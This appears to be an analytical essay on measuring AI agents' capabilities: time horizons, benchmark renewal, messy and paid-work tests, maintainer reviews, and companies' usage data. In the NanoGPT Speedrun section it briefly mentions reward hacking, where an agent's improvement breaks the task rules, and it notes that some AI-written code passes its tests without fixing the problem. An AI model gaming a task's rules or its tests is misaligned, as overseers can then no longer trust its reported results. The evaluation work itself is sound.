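An evaluator can also choose tasks on which it is always possible to do better. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. This task also helped METR distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Fable 5.1, which a pass-or-fail task that both models could complete would not have done.

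When a task has no pass mark, the evaluator needs people's results to compare with the agents'. People and agents start from the same program, and the evaluator records the best result each has reached after different amounts of time. In the invented figures below, the starting program takes 100 minutes to train the model.

| Working time | Training time reached by a person | Training time reached by an agent |
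| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 95 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 8 hours | 80 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 32 hours | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |

The agent is ahead after two and eight hours, but the person has overtaken it by 32. The agent makes quick gains and then slows down, so an evaluator who stopped at eight hours would conclude that the agent was better. The time the person takes to catch up is also a result in hours, and it will increase if later agents stay ahead for longer.

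Comparing people and agents at equal cost can give a different result from comparing them at equal time. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, eight hours of a person's time costs $400, plus the cost of the computers for the experiments. The same $400 might pay for one hour of an agent's work, or for several copies that each try a different idea. Equal cost matters most to a company choosing whom to give a job to, while equal time matters to someone with a deadline.

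The human results remain useful as long as the task stays the same, so evaluating a new model requires only running that model. But unlike hours, the scores can't be compared across tasks. Cutting the training time from 100 minutes to 90 is probably easier than cutting it from 60 to 54, although both are 10% improvements. If progress slows, the cause may be the hardware's limits rather than the agent's. An evaluator would need many such tasks to tell whether an agent was generally good at research or just at this kind of optimisation.

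The competition's code is public, so a model may also have seen earlier competitors' best ideas in its training data. METR has changed the rules, which makes it harder to copy a complete solution but doesn't hide the ideas. Reward hacking is also harder to score than on a pass-or-fail task, where a reviewer can change a success to a failure. If one of an agent's twenty improvements breaks the rules, the reviewer has to work out how fast the program would have been without it.

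Evaluators can lose the advantage of open-ended scoring when they reduce the scores to pass or fail. Scores on RE-Bench tasks can go well past what people achieved, but under METR's pass mark, an agent that far outperforms people gets the same credit as one that barely beats their average.

### Benchmarks renewed on a schedule

A benchmark's organiser can replace its questions regularly, for example with programming problems published in the past month. A model that finished training before the problems appeared cannot have memorised the answers. The organiser can then publish the old questions so that outsiders can check them for faults without harming the next edition.

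Each edition will differ somewhat in difficulty, however, so the organiser needs to run an old model on the new edition to compare scores. Suppose that last year's model scored 70% on the spring edition and 58% on the autumn edition, while a new model scores 66% on the autumn edition. The new model is better, but its score is below 70% because the autumn questions are harder. Using the linking formula with equal slopes, we can estimate that the new model would have scored about 77% on the spring edition.

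The old model serves the same purpose here as the bridging models in the earlier example, but the organiser can no longer run it on new questions once its developer withdraws it. It is therefore worth running the current models on each new edition as soon as it appears. Using more than one helps in case one happens to suit the new questions. The organiser could instead keep some questions from one edition to the next, but those are the most likely to leak.

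Replacing tasks regularly works best when a program can grade the answers and no human has to be timed on them. If METR replaced a quarter of its 228 tasks every three months and wanted four human attempts at each new one, it would need 912 attempts a year, more than the roughly 800 used for its entire first suite. New tasks can also contain new faults, and a short schedule leaves less time to find them.

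Fresh questions don't prevent saturation. If a model can solve nearly all programming problems of one kind, it will solve nearly all of next month's too. The organiser has to make the questions harder as well as newer, and comparisons with earlier editions then depend more on the models tested on both.

### Tasks lengthened by construction

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled steps. It measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. An expert's demonstration or a program that finds the best solution can establish this number without timing anyone.

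One of their example tasks is to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200 on a website. The shortest route takes eight actions, starting with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating, and ending at the checkout. If an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at the price filter, the task is still eight actions long, and the other 42 are due to the agent's inefficiency. Counting the agent's actions would mix task length with inefficiency, so a struggling agent would seem to be doing longer tasks than a good one.

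HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as one or two permission checks when an agent changes files, or two or three extra filters in a database query. Breadth extension combines separate tasks, with a total length of

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε

where ε is the extra work of managing them together. A robot that has stacked some cubes, for example, may have to check that it did not knock over a cylinder in the process. Three eight-action tasks with four actions of coordination would make a task of 28 actions.

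Researchers can check why agents fail on long tasks by testing them on several lengths of the same task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it should complete 85% of eight-step tasks and 52% of 32-step tasks. If it completes only 30% of the longer ones, mistakes are becoming more frequent as the task goes on, perhaps because the agent is forgetting its instructions. This is harder to check with METR's tasks, because the long ones differ from the short ones in many ways besides length.

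Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models in four kinds of environment: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Planning and memory errors made up a larger share of failures as tasks got longer. A language model assigned the causes of failure, and on a trial set of 40 runs its agreement with human labels was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human annotators was lower, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the causes are not very clear even to people.

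Step counts aren't comparable across environments. Simulated robots could fail completely once a task required three steps in a row, while web agents handled a similar number. Reports of a ten-step result must therefore name the environment, and converting the steps into hours requires timing people.

A longer task also isn't necessarily harder in the way that matters. By METR's definition, three unrelated purchases are three short tasks, and combining them adds only the work of coordinating them. Extra permission checks test whether an agent can keep going without losing track, but not whether it can solve a problem that takes an expert a week to understand. HORIZON is better suited to finding out why agents fail than to extending METR's scale.

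An evaluator can produce new versions with little effort, changing the names, files and numbers each time so that memorising one answer doesn't help much. But a developer could train a model on the same pattern of extensions. The model would then do better on every new version without necessarily getting better at long tasks in general.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Comparability over time | Cost | Resistance to leaks | Ease of interpretation |
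| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | Good if old and new tasks are of similar kinds and the same models attempt both | Very high, especially for human times | Good while the tasks stay private | High, if people's times are measured |
| Linked benchmarks | Good while enough models take several benchmarks | Very low | Depends on the original benchmarks | Low, since a unit has no everyday meaning |
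| No maximum score | Good within one task | High at first, then moderate | Weak if good solutions are public | High for one task, low across tasks |
| Scheduled renewal | Poor unless old models take each new edition | Moderate, or very high with human times | Strong against memorised answers | High within an edition |
| Lengthened tasks | Good within one environment | Low | Moderate, since developers can train on the pattern | High for steps, but steps don't convert into hours |

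The choice between linked benchmarks and long tasks depends on the question. A developer that wants to know whether progress has sped up can start with linked benchmarks, because they cover the most models at the lowest cost. An evaluator that must judge whether an agent can complete a month-long research project needs long tasks, because no index can show what happens in the fourth week. A few carefully timed long tasks can also strengthen an index by adding harder items at the top, provided that enough older models attempt them too.

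Almost all of these methods depend on running the same models on old and new tasks, which is easy while the models are available but impossible once developers withdraw them. Evaluators should therefore run today's best models on a new suite even if the models will fail most of it, because a score of 10% now gives evaluators a baseline for measuring how far a stronger model has come.

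## Testing whether results carry over to other work

New suites of longer software tasks can keep the measurement going, but they don't test whether the results carry over to other kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have complete instructions, and a program can score the results. Much paid work differs in all of these respects.

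*Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) describes two more differences. Work persistence concerns when a job ends. An agent that fixes a bug for SWE-bench is done once it delivers the fix, but someone who maintains a program also has to answer reviewers and deal with any problems the fix causes later. Work openness is how much the worker has to find out while working, including which files and rules matter. Most of METR's tasks are low on both.

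Researchers have tested agents on tasks from other fields, tasks judged by a person instead of a program, and tasks where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. These tests often change several things at once, so it isn't always clear which difference caused a low score.

### Other fields

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores. Where it had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it could fit a curve in the usual way. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both the horizon h and the slope. METR then assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score:

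score = average over all tasks of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. An agent that scores 60% would get a horizon of about 1.8 hours. If the true slope were 1.2, the correct horizon would be 1.5 hours, so the assumed slope causes only a small error. But with the same true slope, an agent that scores 95% would get a horizon of 47 hours when the correct one is 12. METR warns that the method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

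| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, mathematics and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Records of Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
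| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes in programming would have had a horizon of about two minutes in computer use, where it had to click through menus. Poor tools may explain part of this gap, since OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text.

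Video length hardly affected success on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure is weak evidence of the model's ability, because a question about a long video can be as simple as one about a short video. Pay was also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

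METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, many of the human times were estimates, and the range of fields was narrow. The benchmarks test few of the skills required for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is across all work.

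According to an essay in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter, the variation in AI agents' time horizons between fields is probably the main reason many jobs that take a person ten minutes or an hour remain unautomated, even though agents' horizons in software are longer than that.

### Two tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use work that people do for a living, but agents' scores on them are very different.

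OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which ask for products such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 48%, the highest at launch, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

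*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

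The scoring rules don't explain the difference between 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. An agent as good as a professional would win about half of its comparisons on GDPval, plus any ties. It would score close to 100% on the Remote Labor Index, because clients had accepted the freelancers' work. The GDPval result is therefore close to professional level, while the Remote Labor Index result is far below it.

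The choice of projects probably matters most. GDPval tasks come with background files and specify the output, usually a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can make by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to work in several kinds of media and check the result by eye or ear. They are also longer, and one bad flaw can ruin a project, whereas flawed work can still win on GDPval if the professional's version is worse.

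Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these scores are better evidence of how much the selection of paid work matters than of what agents can do in December 2026.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for an effect of messiness within METR's own suite. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes on its own, and success criteria that the instructions don't state. The longer tasks in the suite had about three of these features on average, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

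Agents did worse on the messier tasks than predicted from how long the tasks took humans. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, agents had improved at similar rates on both. This is useful evidence because the same agents attempted both groups in the same setup. However, even the messier group was fairly clean, since a program scored nearly all of its tasks.

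### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in certain cases. The program's maintainers also care whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids breaking anything the tests don't cover. METR has run two studies of how often code that passes the tests would also satisfy maintainers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
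| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Average size of the human solution | More than 500 lines changed | About 17 lines changed |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four maintainers of the projects |
| Acceptance rate for human solutions | No comparison | 68% |
| Result for AI solutions | None acceptable as submitted | About half of those that passed the tests acceptable, after adjusting for the human rate |

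In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests about 38% of the time. METR's staff judged that none of the passing solutions was ready to use, and that fixing one would take 20 to 30 minutes on average. Common problems included missing tests and documentation. Since 38% of 18 tasks is about seven, the true share of passing solutions that are ready to use could be well above zero. If it were 35%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all seven would be judged not ready.

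For the second study, METR (2026) recruited maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them years before.

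A reviewer who rejects a third of good human code will also reject some good AI code, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 24% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 35%. Across the five models, adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below automatic test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human solutions. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, so the model in the example could have an adjusted score between 30% and 44%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have accepted some of the old solutions because they recognised them, which would make the human rate too high and the AI scores too low.

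Some solutions that passed the tests failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the gap was not just a matter of style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these basic faults in its passing solutions. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

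METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing solutions to 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests. Correcting for such cases barely changed the results. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more tests that failed correct solutions, but it covered only problems that a strong model had trouble solving.

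If success falls with task length as it typically does in METR's suite, lowering an agent's score from 60% to 36% is roughly equivalent to cutting its time horizon to a third. This gap is much smaller than the one between programming and computer use. But these were small fixes, and the 2025 study suggests that the gap may be wider on large ones. METR suspects that scores on other benchmarks need similar caution, including those on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model makes the comparisons.

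METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and can revise the code. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the rejections for poor quality. But a maintainer's comments would count as human help, so an agent that needs one round of review can be useful without having done the task on its own.

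### Research without clear feedback

People largely agree about what a good software fix does, but it may take months to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judging research ideas. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

One test asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. The same account reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth building, but they give different impressions of how close the models are to producing useful designs. It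 would help to know how often METR's staff consider a colleague's design useful when they don't know who wrote it. If they considered one in ten useful, a few failures by a model would be little evidence that it does worse than the staff.

The other task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it assessed Opus 5.5. People have already rated the arguments in that test, which makes a model's judgement easier to score because its ratings can be compared with theirs. But the test measures agreement with those people, so it could undervalue a model that noticed something they had missed.

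METR also has a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR used it to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Such tasks can reveal mistakes that a program would miss. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model focused on the wrong information and on poor measures of success.

### A fixed lag or a growing gap

Agents clearly do worse on much of this work than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about whether agents are improving at it as quickly.

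On one view, the autonomy boundary for messy work is lower but moves at about the same speed. Messy work is then simply some way behind. If its horizon is k times shorter and both horizons double every D months, the lag is

lag = D × log₂ k

If horizons double every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter is about 23 months behind, and one three times shorter is about six months behind. METR described computer use as about two years behind programming and mathematics.

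On the other view, automatic grading selects the work that training makes models best at, because developers can train models on tasks that a program can grade. Training is harder when success takes months to become clear or depends on an expert's opinion. Progress on such work may then be slower, which would widen the gap. If horizons double every four months on work that a program can grade and every eight months on other work, the ratio between them will grow eightfold in two years.

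The best evidence for a fixed lag is that agents improved at similar rates on METR's messier and less messy tasks, and that horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for programming. The improvement in designing evaluations also shows that progress extends to some work that only people can judge. But nearly all the tasks in the two growth-rate comparisons were graded automatically, so neither tests what happens without automatic grading. Driving, the only field in METR's comparison of fields that didn't rely on a benchmark, improved most slowly, but it differs from office work in too many other ways for this to settle the question.

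Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which gives some support to the idea of a growing gap. WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no speed-up, gives models no external tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent training had not focused on that setup. This evidence is weak because WeirdML V2 has a short record.

The maintainers' reviews are more direct evidence, because the same code was also scored by automatic tests. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

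Even a reliable difference in percentage points would not show that the boundary for usable code is moving more slowly. If the log-odds of acceptance were always one unit below the log-odds of passing the tests, the two would improve at the same rate on that scale, but the gap between them in percentage points would still change as they improved.

| Stage | Solutions that pass the tests | Solutions that maintainers accept | Gap |
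| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Middle | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| Late | 88% | 73% | 15 points |

The gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks, even though the lag stays the same. Researchers would have to compare horizons or log-odds instead to distinguish a fixed lag from slower progress.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is already growing, based on OpenAI's and Google's data on work that employees delegate to AI. Naam makes a good point that tests graded by a program tend to leave out ambiguous work. His estimate of how fast the gap is growing is less secure because, for recent models, he converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, and that conversion is least reliable beyond the range METR can measure. If the converted horizons are too long, some of the gap comes from the conversion.

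The evidence therefore shows that agents can do less on their own when work is messy much more clearly than it shows how fast they are improving at such work. METR wrote in 2025 that it didn't know whether real work differed from benchmarks by a constant factor or in its rate of improvement, and later studies have not settled this. Someone who extends METR's trend to research or management should allow for both possibilities. If an agent needed a horizon 16 times longer to handle such work, those four doublings would take 16 months if the horizon doubled every four months and 32 months if it doubled every eight.

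A better test would give the same messy tasks to several generations of models. Each time, people would grade a mix of human and agent work without knowing which was which. The graders' standards would also have to stay the same. METR points out that open-source projects may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. An evaluator could check for this by keeping some old solutions from both people and agents and having each new group of graders score them again. This would take a lot of experts' time, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

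## Observing agents in real use

Companies that run agents have records of many real jobs, including messy ones that nobody would put in a test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, and nobody had to write the tasks or pay people to attempt them. But users chose the tasks and could step in whenever they liked, so these records reflect what people trust an agent to do as well as what it can finish.

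METR gives each agent the same tasks. In real use, the overall success rate is

success rate = Σ (share of delegated tasks of type i) × (success rate on type i)

A better agent has a higher success rate, but the share of tasks people delegate to it depends on the users, who tend not to delegate work they expect the agent to get wrong. If people in one company delegate a tenth of their tasks and the agent completes 90% of them, it does 9% of the company's tasks. If people in another company delegate half of their tasks and their agent completes 50% of them, it does 25% of the company's tasks despite its lower success rate.

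### How long people let Claude Code work

Anthropic used two sources. The first is Claude Code, its own product, where it can follow a session from start to finish. The second is its public interface (API), which other companies use to build agents on its models. There it sees only separate tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and can't join them into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

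To measure how long Claude works without stopping, Anthropic timed each turn, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The increase was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

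The 99.9th percentile of turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, and that new users changed the mix, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Growth alone could have this effect. Suppose new users produce as many turns as existing users but no long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the percentile falls even though nobody has changed their habits. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the figure rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

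People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

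That is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different people. The auto-approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Separating the two effects would require comparing the early and late sessions of the same people. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two per person on average, so it is better suited to comparing users than to following them over time.

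On the API, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex work (67%) than on the simplest (87%). The involvement figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A person might also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures are hard to extend to fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

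### Can models handle more than users allow?

Anthropic gives two main arguments for its conclusion that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly. Anthropic would expect a jump with each new release if the models' ability had been the only limit, so this suggests that something else was changing too, such as users' trust or the product. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so sudden improvements in ability could also produce a smooth increase.

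The other argument uses data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during this period, and a more capable model would produce the same result, so these figures don't show that Claude had unused ability.

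Anthropic mentions METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 alongside a 99.9th percentile running time of about 42 minutes in Claude Code. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, since METR's figure is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR's estimate also assumes 50% reliability. Someone who needs 80% would need to give the agent tasks four to six times shorter, and doing so would be sensible caution rather than a failure to use the agent's full ability.

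Claude's reasons for stopping are better evidence. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 12% of its stops were to request missing passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Users could have prevented many of these without a better model, by giving access or permission at the start. Stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to clarify a vague request (13%) are harder to remove, because an agent that carried on regardless might well finish but produce something the user didn't want.

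So there is probably an overhang, at least where the limit is a setting or a missing password, but Anthropic's data can't show how large it is. A company could measure it by letting the agent continue without approval in a random selection of suitable sessions, then having people judge the results of all the suitable sessions without knowing which had skipped approval. If the results were just as good without approval, the approvals had been restricting the agent without improving its work.

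### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete the work its researchers give them. It published two reports in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI didn't time people doing the tasks, whereas METR does for many of its own. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and points on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty.

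Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose a classifier labels the outcomes of 30 tasks out of 100 as uncertain, and 32 of the other 70 succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. If researchers often abandon poor work without recording why, the uncertain tasks would include a higher share of failures than the rest, and the reported rate would be too high.

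Classifier errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the classifier correctly identified 90% of successes and 90% of failures, a true rate of 16% would appear as 23% and a true rate of 45% would appear as 46%, so a change of 29 percentage points would be reported as 23.

The November report used an updated method and counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two ranges of human time, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows are calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of rates, assuming every task falls at the middle of its range.

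| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon barely changes, because the October curve is shallower. The 80% figures are rough, since they come from extending a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than either range. Still, they suggest that agents at OpenAI became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

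Success also varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. A single time horizon for "research" would hide this difference.

Counting only successes without intervention is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the success rate with help allowed must have been more than twice the rate without it. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, since researchers may step in to save time or because they have changed their mind. Nobody can intervene in METR's tests, so the agent gets the chance to recover from its own mistakes.

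This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. An agent can be useful on a three-day task with occasional corrections and still fail most six-hour tasks when left alone.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time is weak evidence of what they finished. Researchers seem to value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

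### When people delegate different work

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better task choices could explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. The two success rates by type of work can illustrate how large this effect might be if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code.

| | Success on monitoring | Success on serving code | Share of tasks that are monitoring | Overall success |
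| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 79% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Same agent, more monitoring | 79% | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| Better agent, less monitoring | 89% | 45% | 10% | 49% |

Between the first and second rows, overall success rises by about 16 points even though the agent does not improve. Between the second and third, the agent gets much better at both kinds of work, but overall success rises by only about three points because researchers now trust it with more of the difficult work. A change in delegation can therefore hide an agent's progress or make it appear to progress when it has not.

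Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group. OpenAI's September report found that the mix of tasks changed between January and August. Research and infrastructure code, the largest category in January, kept growing, but technical help and the monitoring of runs also increased notably. More monitoring would raise the success rate if agents were already good at it, but OpenAI says that researchers were also delegating more ambitious requests, which would lower it. The direction of the overall bias isn't clear.

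One remedy is to calculate the success rate for each type of work and then average those rates with the same weights every month. In the table above, the average would then stay the same between the first two rows and rise clearly between the last two. This method still misses changes within a type, such as researchers learning to write clearer instructions. To catch those, OpenAI could turn part of the usage record into a test by keeping a sample of old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running new models on them.

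Anthropic has tried a measure that depends less on what people choose to delegate. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The denominator is all the work, weighted by human working time, so people can't raise the figure simply by delegating fewer hard tasks. But "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the work may have included help that OpenAI would count as an intervention. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company's agents are better.

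Google's assessment is more reserved. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are being automated but humans remain involved. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a team can automate how it monitors experiments and still wait just as long for someone to decide which experiment to run. Google's documentation for the model also includes data on how AI performs in the company's own work, and one critic of benchmarks has presented these data alongside OpenAI's.

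### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, compared the task lengths at which agents reach 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that benchmarks would suggest for the same models. The benchmark lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had already set out his doubts about runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

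Naam also used the best model available on 1 September instead of the companies' own models, and got a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI estimate is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's published success rates, so Naam's reading of the internal data looks reasonable.

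The benchmark horizons are less certain because Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR never measured them. If he used the same 12 minutes throughout, a ratio of 33 means the converted 80% horizon of OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours. Their 50% horizon would usually be four to six times longer, or roughly 26 to 40 hours, which is too long to confirm with METR's task suite.

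Naam also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. That comparison needs no index, but it tests a forecast rather than METR's benchmark, whose measurements could be sound even if the forecast is far too optimistic.

### How much the objections explain

Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and some real tasks may be impossible.

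The index could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. METR did measure Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, more than five times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The models in use at OpenAI by the autumn were newer and probably at least as capable, so errors in the conversion are unlikely to explain more than a factor of about six in the 33-fold gap.

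A lead by Anthropic doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, since Naam calculated them for the companies' own models. It could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which are about four times higher and use the best model from any company. Anthropic's agents might also do better in daily work than their benchmark scores suggest, but outsiders can't test this until Anthropic publishes comparable success rates. Naam complains that the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic.

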